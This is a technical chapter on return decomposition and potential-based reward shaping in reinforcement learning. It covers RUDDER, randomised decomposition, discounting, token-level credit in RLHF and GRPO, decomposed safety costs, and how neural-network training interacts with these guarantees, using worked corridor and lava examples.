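Some safety signals arrive only when an episode is over. For example, an inspector may check a robot after each trip and report one number for damage, or a program may give one score to a chatbot's whole answer. The learner has to work out which of its actions led to that number. Return decomposition makes this easier by replacing the final signal with per-step signals that add up to the same total.

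### Return equivalence

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The processes are strictly return-equivalent if every possible sequence of states and actions also has the same expected total reward in both. Rewards may depend on the whole history, not just on the current state and action.

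The proof that such processes share their optimal policies is short. Let $P_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the sequence $\tau$, and let $G(\tau)$ be the expected total reward along it. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

The probability $P_\pi(\tau)$ depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, not on the rewards. A redistribution that keeps every $G(\tau)$ the same therefore keeps every $J(\pi)$ the same, and so the optimal policies too.

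Potential shaping shifts all returns by a constant, but spreading an end-of-episode signal over individual steps leaves them unchanged, so a minimum return or a cost budget needs no correction. This assumes that episodes end and that the learner does not discount.

A limit on single episodes needs more care because $G(\tau)$ is an average. Two trips with the same states and actions may end with different amounts of damage. The designer can divide among the steps either the damage the inspector reported or the average damage for such trips. Spreading the average preserves a budget on expected cost but can change the share of trips that exceed the limit.

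### Charging each step for the change in the prediction

RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final return after every step of an episode. It then assigns each step the change in the prediction. These changes telescope, so they sum to the last prediction.

Suppose the wet corridor contains a puddle one time in ten, hitting it does 10 units of damage, and the inspector reports the damage at the end of the trip. With a perfect predictor, the predicted damage is 1 unit once the robot has chosen the corridor. The prediction rises to 10 if the robot hits the puddle and falls to 0 if it doesn't. The choice of route is therefore assigned 1 unit of damage, and the next step is assigned 9 or $-1$. The totals are 10 and 0, which match the inspector's reports.

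The later changes average $0.1 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, so the robot can judge its choice of route by the first cost alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal when expected future rewards are zero. They prove that each step's expected reward must then equal the difference between successive action values, and that such a reward generally depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. The example also has a negative cost, so the methods described earlier that require nonnegative costs would fail here.

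Real predictors make mistakes. If the network never detects the puddle, it predicts 1 throughout and assigns every wet trip a total of 1. RUDDER therefore adds a final correction equal to the reported return minus everything already assigned, which here is 9 or $-1$. This restores the exact total however bad the predictor is, so the optimal policies stay unchanged. A bad predictor still helps less with learning, and it can add misleading rewards at intermediate steps.

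The network can also predict too late to be useful. If the last state records the damage, the network can predict the cost from that state alone, which leaves the whole cost on the last step. To discourage this, the method feeds the network differences between successive states and actions.

On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives. On 52 Atari games, adding it to a standard algorithm raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 23, with the clearest gains in games where rewards were long delayed. These results don't follow from the theorem, which is about which policies are optimal, not whether training finds them.

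### Least-squares, randomised and uniform redistribution

Other methods drop the final payment and rely on a good fit. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, compare three of them. Least-squares decomposition learns a reward $\hat R(s,a)$ for each state and action by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(R_{\text{ep}}(\tau) - \sum_{t} \hat R(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big],$$

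where $R_{\text{ep}}(\tau)$ is the signal at the end of the episode. It conserves the total exactly only on episodes where the error is zero.

Some signals cannot be fitted exactly. One example comes from the earlier rule that the robot must use each of two actions exactly once. Suppose an inspector gives 1 to episodes that obey this rule and 0 to the others. If all four action sequences are equally common in the data, the least-squares fit gives every episode a total of 0.5, so it does not distinguish episodes that obey the rule from those that break it. RUDDER can handle this case because its reward for the second action may depend on the first.

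Summing over every step of a long episode is expensive, so Ren and colleagues estimate the sum from $K$ randomly chosen steps out of $T$. They prove that this adds a penalty to the least-squares loss:

$$T^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat R\big]\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where the variance is taken over the steps of an episode and then averaged over episodes. The penalty favours rewards that vary little from step to step. It vanishes when $K = T$. When $K = 1$ and all episodes have the same length, the result is uniform redistribution: each state-action pair receives the average of $R_{\text{ep}}/T$ over the episodes that contain it.

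The penalty can badly distort a cost. Suppose every trip has three steps: a hall, then a wet or a dry passage, then a door. Wet trips cost 1 and dry trips cost nothing, and one recorded trip in ten was wet. Minimising each loss exactly gives these totals, without discounting:

| Method | Total cost of a wet trip | Total cost of a dry trip | Policies within a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($K=3$) | 1 | 0 | $p \le 0.5$ |
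| Randomised ($K=2$) | 0.70 | 0.03 | $p \le 0.7$ |
| Uniform ($K=1$) | 0.40 | 0.07 | All |

Uniform redistribution spreads part of each wet trip's cost over the hall and the door, where the many dry trips dilute it. Wet trips still cost more than dry ones, so a learner that only minimised cost would choose correctly, but a learner with a budget would not. Ren and colleagues designed their method for rewards. In their tests on simulated robots, the penalty was crucial to good performance.

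Let $e(\tau)$ be the error in the total for episode $\tau$. Each policy's expected return changes by the average of $e(\tau)$ over the episodes it produces. If the error never exceeds $\epsilon$ in size, the policy that looks best is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the true best. In the original corridor, the short route is better by 0.9, so errors smaller than 0.45 cannot change which route looks best. With a budget, however, even a small error can change which policies are acceptable, as the earlier example of an underestimated cost showed.

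A small training loss does not bound $\epsilon$, because the loss is an average over past episodes and a new policy may more often produce episodes where the error is large.

### The discounting trap

Return decomposition preserves the undiscounted return, but it can change which policies are optimal when the learner discounts, as many do. In the corridor, the short route is worth 9 and the long one 8.1 only because the reward of 10 arrives a step later on the long route. A perfect return predictor predicts 10 from the first step on either route, so the whole reward moves to that step. Both routes are then worth 10, and every policy is optimal instead of only $p = 1$.

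Spreading the reward evenly does less harm here. The short route is worth $5 + 4.5 = 9.5$ and the long one about 9.03, so the short route is still better, but by 0.47 instead of 0.9. Ren and colleagues' method has this mismatch because it fits per-step rewards to undiscounted totals and then uses them to train a learner that discounts.

The trap affects costs too. If the inspector reports the wet corridor's cost of 1 at the end of the short route, on the second step, it counts as 0.9. A budget of 0.5 then allows $p \le 0.556$. Moving the cost to the first step, when the robot enters the corridor, lowers the limit to $p \le 0.5$. This stricter limit is correct if the designer set the budget for costs counted at the moment of harm. Moving a cost later, such as by reporting all costs at the end, loosens the limit.

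In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) delay rewards to test learners with memory. They prove that the delay preserves the optimal policies when returns are undiscounted, and add that with discounting, a reward delayed by $k$ steps must be divided by $\gamma^k$. A reward moved $k$ steps earlier must therefore be multiplied by $\gamma^k$. In the corridor, this places a reward of 9 on the first step of the short route and 8.1 on that of the long one, which restores the original returns.

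The same correction applies to a learned predictor. If $g_k$ is the predicted discounted return after step $k$, that step should receive $(g_k - g_{k-1})/\gamma^{k-1}$. This makes late corrections very large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, correcting an error of 1 at step 100 requires a reward adjustment of about 34,000. Training without discounting is often more practical, but the corridor's two routes then have equal returns even before any redistribution, so a designer who prefers the short route would have to add an explicit time penalty.

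### One score for a whole answer

Language models are usually trained without discounting, which avoids this problem. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the finished answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly its last layer draws on each token. The weights add up to 1. If an answer has three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a score of 4, the tokens receive 2, 1 and 1.

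Chan and colleagues justify this as potential shaping. They define the potential of a partial answer as the finished answer's score times the total attention weight so far, so each new token adds its own share. The proof has a gap at the end of the episode, where the potential equals the full score instead of zero, so the shaping sum leaves a term that depends on the answer. The potential also depends on how the model will finish the answer, which can vary under random sampling even when the partial answer is the same.

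The conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. In the basic version, each token receives its share of the score and the last token also receives the full original score, so an answer that scored 4 now gets a total of 8. Doubling every answer's total leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. But training usually also includes a KL penalty, and doubling the score without doubling the penalty changes which policy is optimal.

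A second version avoids this by mixing the two signals:

$$\hat R_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,r + (1-\beta)\,R_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight, $r$ is the score, and $R_t$ is $r$ on the last token and zero before it. The total is always $r$, so the new process is strictly return-equivalent to the old one. This also covers $\beta = 1$, which Chan and colleagues leave out of their guarantee although it worked well in their experiments.

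Any weights that add up to 1 would pass the same test. *SCAR* (2025) objects that attention is only a heuristic proxy for importance. It instead splits the score among pieces of text according to their Shapley values, which measure how much each piece adds to the score on average when combined with different sets of other pieces. If both methods conserve the total, the choice between them affects how fast the model learns but not which policies are optimal. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) gives up such constraints to handle more kinds of task, and concedes that potential-based methods offer stronger guarantees.

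### Credit within a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a program checks only the final answer. Many developers train these models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question. GRPO then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a useful step gets as much credit as a pointless detour. According to a survey by Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a response to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000 tokens.

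*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to this setting. It splits the chain of thought into segments and, at each boundary, measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer and the reference solution, given the text so far. A segment's credit is the change in these probabilities. This needs no second model and no extra text, though training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The estimate undervalues solutions that differ from the reference, so a segment that makes progress towards a different valid solution can lose credit.

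They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and compared the method with GRPO on five mathematics tests:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Minerva | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| MATH-500 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.823 |

The gains over GRPO are small. Each AIME test has 30 questions, so even the largest difference amounts to fewer than two questions. In a second experiment, a smaller model trained with the method scored higher than published GRPO models on three tests and lower on two.

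Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the segment weights must add up to 1 for return equivalence. Their main experiment divides each weight by the sum of the absolute values, so the weights can add up to less than 1. If three segments change the probability by 0.6, $-0.2$ and 0.4, the normalised weights are 0.5, $-0.17$ and 0.33, which add up to 0.67. An answer with a segment that lowers the probability therefore carries less total weight than an answer without one. The second experiment uses a softmax, which makes every weight positive and the total 1.

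### Moving a reward and moving an advantage

Ielanskyi and colleagues also argue that several variants of GRPO break return equivalence and so change the optimal policy. GRPO weights each token by one divided by the answer's length, so the weights in each answer add up to 1. BNPO instead divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO by the maximum number allowed, so both give longer answers a larger total weight.

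This argument treats a weight on a token's advantage as if it were a reward paid at that token. Suppose the first token of a ten-token answer decides whether the answer is right. If an engineer moves the whole reward to the last token, the first token still gets credit, because the algorithm evaluates each token by the rewards that follow it. If the engineer instead gives the last token's advantage a weight of 10 and all the others a weight of 0, the average weight is still 1, but the model never learns to choose the right first token.

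To follow the gradient of expected reward, training can multiply every token's update by the answer's full advantage. Dividing all these updates by one constant changes only the step size. Dividing them by each answer's own length can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a model can approach a problem in two ways. The first is right 60% of the time and always takes 100 tokens. The second is right 50% of the time, and takes 100 tokens when right and 1,000 when wrong. If the model uses both equally often, the mean reward is 0.55. Leaving out the standard deviation, which is the same for the whole group, the average update towards each approach is

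$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.45 - 0.4 \times 0.55}{100} = 0.0005 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.45}{100} - \frac{0.5 \times 0.55}{1000} \approx 0.0020.$$

Training favours the worse approach because its long wrong answers receive a tenth of the penalty per token. With a constant divisor, training favours the better one. Here the variants are closer to the original objective than GRPO is, even though their weights do not add up to 1. Weighting a segment by its share of the credit is sound only if that share accurately estimates how much the segment changed the expected reward.

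Two later methods conserve the average advantage. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, train models to give each remembered fact the right influence on an answer. They remove facts from the prompt, measure how the probability of each token changes, and move the advantage towards the affected tokens with multipliers that average 1. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, do the same for several rewards at once, using weights

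$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q},$$

where $q_t$ measures how relevant token $t$ is to a reward and $\bar q$ is the answer's average. Every token keeps at least $1-\beta$ of the advantage, so no early choice goes entirely without credit. In writing database queries, their method raised average accuracy over the baseline from 67.3% to 68.6% for a smaller model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a larger one.

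Zhai and colleagues say that an answer keeps its total credit and only the placement changes, which is true of the weights. But the method then divides by a standard deviation across the batch and caps some of the moved credit, so the final total can differ. Even conserving an average advantage does not establish return equivalence, as the ten-token example shows.

Normalisation also removes the units in which a safety budget is set. If four answers have safety costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, their normalised costs are $-0.5$, $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and 1.5. Costs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 give almost the same values, so redistributing the normalised costs cannot recover whether the harm was large or small.

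GDPO, the baseline in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, normalises each reward separately before adding them up. This keeps a safety reward from being lost in the sum, but makes its weight depend on how often the model's answers are unsafe. With 16 answers and a safety reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.25 when one answer is unsafe and 0.52 when half are, so the gap between a safe and an unsafe answer counts about twice as much in the first group. If all 16 are unsafe, every advantage from the safety reward is zero, so it gives no signal.

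### Decomposing safety costs

Most work on return decomposition deals with task rewards, but some applies it to safety costs. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) starts from constraints written in ordinary language. One part of its network predicts the cost of a whole episode, and another assigns a cost to each step. Training penalises any difference between the episode's cost and the sum of the step costs, so the two match only approximately.

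*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) has an evaluator judge whole trajectories, then treats learning from those judgments as classifying individual states with noisy labels. The labels are noisy because an unsafe trajectory can contain many harmless states. The paper reports performance close to that of a learner that knows the true cost.

*TraCeS* (2025) also learns from labels on whole trajectories, without knowing the cost or the limit. Its policies kept the cost at or below the limit of 25 on most but not all of the eight main test tasks. Its predictions were least consistent for trajectories near the limit, which is where a policy that uses its whole budget operates.

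A safe/unsafe label does not give a total cost to preserve. With a limit of 25, episodes with costs of 26 and 200 are both labeled unsafe. The labels also leave the scale undetermined, because a cost of 1 per violation with a limit of 25 produces the same labels as a cost of 2 with a limit of 50. If the inspector reports the total cost, RUDDER's correction at the final step can make the redistributed costs add up to it exactly during training.

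Step costs that add up exactly to the episode's cost can still be unsuitable if an engineer uses them one at a time, for example to block any action that costs more than 0.5. Suppose a decomposition puts the wet corridor's cost of 1 on the step out of the corridor instead of the step into it. Without discounting, every policy keeps its expected cost, but the 0.5 limit would let the robot enter the corridor and then stop it from leaving.

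Data alone may not be enough to determine which step a cost belongs to. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded episode succeeds. The records are equally consistent with the first action raising the chance of success and with it lowering that chance. Determining which is true requires either returning to the same situation, including the hidden state, and trying the other action, or making further assumptions about how the agent chose.

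## What neural-network training does to the guarantee

The theorems so far compare policies by their returns. They assume that the learner can choose any policy, and they do not address how it finds one. A neural network can represent only some policies, and training reaches one of them through many small updates. A designer who changes a reward therefore has to check whether the best policy the network can represent stays the same and whether training still finds it.

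Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, distinguish which policies are optimal from how fast an agent learns. They use a language model's score for an agent's progress as a potential. Since the shaping theorem holds for any bounded potential, they conclude that a poor one "can only slow learning". Later experiments show that it can also do harm during training.

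### When the best policy is out of reach

Suppose a robot can take three routes worth 9, 8.1 and 5, and an engineer changes the reward in a way that swaps the last two values. The route worth 9 still ranks first, so the optimal policies are the same. But suppose the robot's network cannot represent a policy that takes this route, perhaps because the turning looks like a dead end on its camera. The best remaining route is the one originally worth 8.1, but the changed reward makes the robot choose the one originally worth 5.

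A change that preserves the whole policy ordering cannot cause this loss. The best policy in any class remains the best after the change, however that class is restricted, for example by a small network, partial observation of the state or a ban on randomised policies. Under the conditions given earlier, this holds for potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states.

The original shaping theorem covers policies that depend on the full state. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that the shaping terms telescope along every path, so the result also covers policies that depend on a partial view of the state. If an episode stops at a time limit without the final potential being set to zero, the gap in return between two policies can change by at most $2\gamma^T\max|\Phi|$. In the paper's experiments, with a limit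 of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is about $0.08\max|\Phi|$.

Limits on the learner's value estimates cause a different problem. Many learners bootstrap, meaning they judge an action by its reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In the corridor, the wet state $w$ and the second dry state $d_2$ are each one step from the goal and worth 10. Suppose they look alike, so the network gives them a single estimate $v$. Without shaping, $v = 10$ is right for both.

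If $d_2$ now has a potential of 4 and every other state has 0, the correct shaped values are 10 for $w$ and 6 for $d_2$, but the network must still give both states the same value, $v$. The short route then looks worth $0.9v$ and the long one $3.24 + 0.81v$, so the long route looks better whenever $v$ is below 36. Since $v$ will settle between 6 and 10, the robot chooses the wrong route. The true shaped returns still favour the short route by 0.9, so a learner that judged each route by its whole return would choose correctly.

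A potential can also help such a learner by supplying information that its estimates lack. Wiewiora suggested this for agents with a restricted representation of the state but left the analysis to future work.

### A potential as a starting guess

For a learner that keeps its values in a table, Wiewiora worked out exactly how shaping affects learning. Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. After each move it changes the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error

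$$\delta = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

One learner starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards, while another starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives none. The shaping reward adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first learner's error, and the $\Phi$ in the second learner's starting estimates adds the same amount to its error. If both learners have the same experiences, their estimates therefore change equally at every update and always differ by $\Phi(s)$.

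In the corridor, the earlier potentials are 9 at both the start and $d_1$, the first dry state. The shaped learner's estimate starts at 0 and the other learner's at 9. When they first step onto the dry route, both have an error of $-0.9$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ their estimates become $-0.45$ and $8.55$.

This gap does not affect a learner that only compares actions with one another, and Wiewiora shows that the most common ways of choosing actions do only that. The result extends to other methods that learn from successive estimates.

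When values are stored in a table, then, shaping acts as a starting guess for them. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the guesses are below the optimal values, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal.

The equivalence was proved for value estimates stored in tables, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. It extends to linear models, which estimate values as weighted sums of features, if some choice of weights reproduces the potential exactly. In such a model, a given error changes the weights by the same amount whatever their current values, which is not true of a neural network.

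Suppose a one-weight model estimates a value as $\theta^2$. One copy starts at $\theta = 1$, and another starts at $\theta = 3$, which adds a potential of 8 to its initial estimate. With learning rate $\alpha$ and error $\delta$, a small update changes the estimate by about $4\alpha\theta^2\delta$. The same error therefore changes the second copy's estimate nine times as much, and the two learners diverge immediately. A programmer can restore the equivalence by adding the potential to the network's output as a fixed term instead of changing the starting weights.

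Rules that depend on the absolute size of the values also break the equivalence. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes in proportion to their values. If the short route has a value of 9 and the other 8.1, the robot takes the short route on 53% of trips. Subtracting a potential of 8 from both leaves 1 and 0.1, which raises the share to 91%. Learners designed to lower uncertain estimates can also be sensitive to such shifts.

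Many programs normalise rewards by dividing them by a running measure of their spread, which can also break the guarantee. A fixed divisor would preserve the policy ordering, because it scales the task reward and the potential alike. But shaping can increase the spread, which shrinks the task reward relative to an entropy bonus. The divisor also changes during training, so the potential an agent gains on entering a state may not cancel what it loses on leaving. Clipping large rewards is worse. If a program clips rewards at 1 and $-1$, an agent can gain 2 per loop by climbing a potential of 3 in three equal steps and dropping back in one.

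### More deaths under the same optimal policy

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how exact potential shaping affects a neural-network learner over 160 training runs. They registered the conditions, measures and tests before each experiment. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only opening in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gave a reward between 0.1 and 1, with more for arriving sooner.

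The agent had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around itself. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy network in small steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each situation, and PPO uses these estimates to evaluate the agent's actions.

One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest safe path. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scaled both to $-1$ at the start and set them to 0 wherever an episode ended in lava or at the goal. A control condition gave a bonus for every move towards the goal without penalizing moves away. Each row of the table below averages 10 runs.

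| Lava task | Average success rate over training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide view, no shaping | 0.56 | 1 | 22.5% |
| Wide view, straight-line potential | 0.45 | 3 | 53.3% |
| Wide view, shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0 | 28.9% |
| Wide view, bonus for progress only | 0.00 | 10 | 7.7% |
| Narrow view, no shaping | 0.44 | 2 | 18.7% |
| Narrow view, straight-line potential | 0.45 | 1 | 58.2% |
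| Narrow view, shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 0 | 43.0% |

In the registered tests, the shortest-path potential had a statistically significant advantage over no shaping with both views, though the wide-view result was only barely significant ($p = 0.0499$). Without shaping, most later failures came from agents that ran out of time before finding the opening, and the shortest-path potential guided agents through it. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to success on the lava task.

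But the straight-line potential more than doubled the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps, even though the optimal policy was the same. The number of deaths may have risen by a larger factor, because more episodes fit into a fixed number of steps when many end early.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted a rise because the potential must be zero where an episode ends. Every other potential in their task is negative, so a step into lava earns a positive shaping reward of $-\Phi(s)$. This reward is about 0.5 halfway to the goal, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 over a whole episode whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal.

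A new agent can still learn to step into lava because its critic's starting estimates are wrong. Halfway to the goal, a correct critic for the shaped problem would estimate a return 0.5 higher than for the task alone. Stepping into lava yields that 0.5 but loses the chance of reaching the goal, so the result would be worse than estimated. An untrained critic estimates a return of about zero, so the same step appears to be a gain of 0.5.

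This cannot be the whole explanation because the shortest-path potential also rewards a step into lava but raised early deaths much less with the wide view. The straight-line potential often points directly at the lava, which probably explains some of the difference. No run on the lava task removed the bonus for dying while keeping the rest of the potential, so the experiment does not show how much each cause contributed.

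As a remedy, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential next to the lava by 0.118, using the straight-line potential and the wide view, but 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. Lowering the potential reduces the reward for approaching the lava, but it increases the reward for the final step into it by the same amount. It can also penalise the opening, because the opening lies in the same line as the lava.

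Early deaths in a simulator waste only computing time, but if a robot learns in a real building, they are the harm the safety signal was meant to prevent. A designer who wants to limit harm during training has to add up the original cost over every training episode, because a proof about the optimal policy does not limit that total. A low total does not mean that the agents learned the task. The progress-only bonus produced the fewest deaths, but only because its agents went round in loops and never learned to reach the goal.

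### Failures that remain unexplained

On the task with a wall instead of lava, all ten unshaped runs with the narrow view learned to reach the goal. With the shortest-path potential, three of ten runs never learned to. Their agents moved in loops until time ran out, although the potential measured the distance to the goal exactly. The registered comparison of success rates was not significant ($p = 0.22$), so chance may explain the difference.

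Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a side effect of discounting. They split each shaping reward into two parts:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma - 1)\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term measures progress. The last term depends only on where the agent is, and when the potential is negative, it adds a small bonus at every step, even if the agent only turns on the spot. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 collected in an episode that reached the goal.

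To test this explanation, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except where an episode ended, which turned the bonus for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the per-step term alone does not explain the loops. They suggest two other possible causes but did not test them. Reward normalisation may have changed the scale of the shaping, or the critic may have been unable to learn the shaped values from a small view. In the second case, places that gave the critic the same input would have had different potentials, as in the corridor example with $w$ and $d_2$.

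The experiment covers two small tasks and one PPO configuration, so it does not show how often such failures occur elsewhere.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues removed the per-step term. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, with potentials for posture, height and joint position. Discounted shaping made learning unstable, so they used a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term and kept 0.99 in the learner. They acknowledge that this gives up strict invariance. Compared with correct shaping, their change adds 1% of the next state's potential to each reward, so an agent that stays in a state forever gains an extra discounted total equal to that state's potential.

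Training became faster and more stable, but it was still only slightly faster with shaping than with the unshaped reward. Shaping's main advantage was that it was far less sensitive than ordinary bonuses to the size of the shaping terms.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant to a potential leaves the policy ordering unchanged, as long as the potential stays at zero where episodes end. But Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the constant can determine whether a learner succeeds in the time available.

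If all of a Q-learner's estimates start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, its first update for an action raises the estimate only when

$$R + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}.$$

The agent then tends to repeat the action. Otherwise, it tends to try another. Adding $c$ to the potential lowers the shaping reward by $(1-\gamma)c$ on every ordinary step, so it can put good and bad actions on the same side of this threshold.

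Müller and Kudenko first used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so the best action earned 0 and any worse one earned less, as in the corridor. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0. When they started at 1, even the best action looked worse after one try, so the agent had to try every action. When they started at $-1$, a bad action could look better after one try, and the agent would keep repeating it. Learning did not converge within 100,000 steps with starting estimates of either 1 or $-1$.

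They then chose the constant to cancel the mismatch between the ordinary step reward and the starting estimates. When only the goal gave a reward, this was the only constant they tried that produced the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant made the potential strongly negative, and in each run the agent either learned quickly or failed completely. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time, because ending an episode anywhere earned a large shaping reward. The bonus for stepping into lava arises in the same way.

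Similar effects appeared with neural networks. In Cart Pole, an agent keeps a pole upright by moving a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, subtracting 100 from the potential adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step and 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls. Over an endless episode, the added 1s also have a discounted total of 100, but an untrained network does not yet predict those later rewards, while the agent receives the 100 as soon as the pole falls. Shifts in this direction kept performance near zero, while shaping with no shift or a shift in the other direction gave better results than no shaping. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, subtracting 100 instead gave the best and most reliable policies.

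A constant changes the reward for every ending equally, so it cannot make good endings attractive and bad ones unattractive. Raising the potential in the lava task would make dying less attractive at first, but also make reaching the goal less attractive.

### Replaying transitions under a changing potential

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to keep improving a potential throughout training without favouring suboptimal policies. The theorem requires each state's potential to be the one that applied when the agent reached that state. This is harder to ensure with experience replay, in which a learner stores old transitions and trains on them again. Bahrpeyma finds that existing theory gives little direct guidance on combining changing potentials with experience replay.

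A program can store each shaped reward as the agent received it. Suppose the wet corridor has two exits, both worth 10. The robot tried one while the corridor's potential was 0 and the other after the potential had risen to 2. The stored rewards make the exits appear to be worth 10 and 8, so the robot prefers the one it tried first.

The alternative is to store the original reward and recalculate the shaping term with the current potential whenever the learner reuses a transition. All the data then describe a single shaped problem with the original policy ordering, but the learner's estimates still reflect the old potential. If the potential of $d_1$ rises by 2, the learner values the long route at $8.1 + 1.8 = 9.9$, more than the short route's 9, until its estimates adjust.

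With a table, the programmer can correct this at once by subtracting the change in potential from the estimates. A network allows the same correction only if it has a separate output term for the potential. Müller and Kudenko leave reusing learned values under a new potential to future work. Recalculating rewards is usually better than storing them, because the errors it causes fade as the estimates adjust, whereas stored rewards can mislead the learner for as long as they remain in memory. If the potential keeps changing quickly, the estimates won't settle under either method.

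### Which optimal policy training finds

A learner that finds an optimal policy may still not find the one the designer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level but learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both policies are optimal as long as the coin stays there, so a transformation that preserves the optimal set keeps both.

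The starting policy can decide between equally good options. Suppose two routes are worth 9 and a third is worth 5, and the robot initially takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A standard policy-gradient method gives each route a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and changes each score in proportion to

$$p_i\,(G_i - J),$$

where $p_i$ is the route's probability, $G_i$ its return and $J$ the average return, here 8. The changes are 0.5, 0.25 and $-0.75$. The route that the robot already preferred therefore pulls ahead of its equal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such patterns as "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

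Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a model trait more common. The framework concerns which policy training finds, but not whether a change to the reward preserves a set of policies.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to predict how a language model's internal features change as it learns to solve mathematics problems. The equation's selection term is the covariance between a trait and reward. In the experiments, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction training moved it, though the size of the change varied between features.

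A change that preserves only the optimal set can redirect early training, as the same covariance shows. If the robot starts by taking the three routes worth 9, 8.1 and 5 equally often, and brakes only on the route worth 8.1, the average return is about 7.37. Braking then has a covariance with return of 0.24, so it becomes more common at first. After the swap, that route appears to be worth 5, so the covariance is $-0.79$ and braking becomes less common from the start. Potential shaping adds the same amount to all three returns, so the covariance stays at 0.24.

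## Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline learner has only a fixed log of past behaviour and, unlike a learner that replays old transitions while collecting new ones, cannot try anything before its policy goes into use. This can suit safety work, because nobody has to send a robot into the wet corridor to train it. But the learner has to guess the value of anything the log doesn't contain, and a change to the reward can make a cautious guess reckless.

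### Why offline learners are pessimistic

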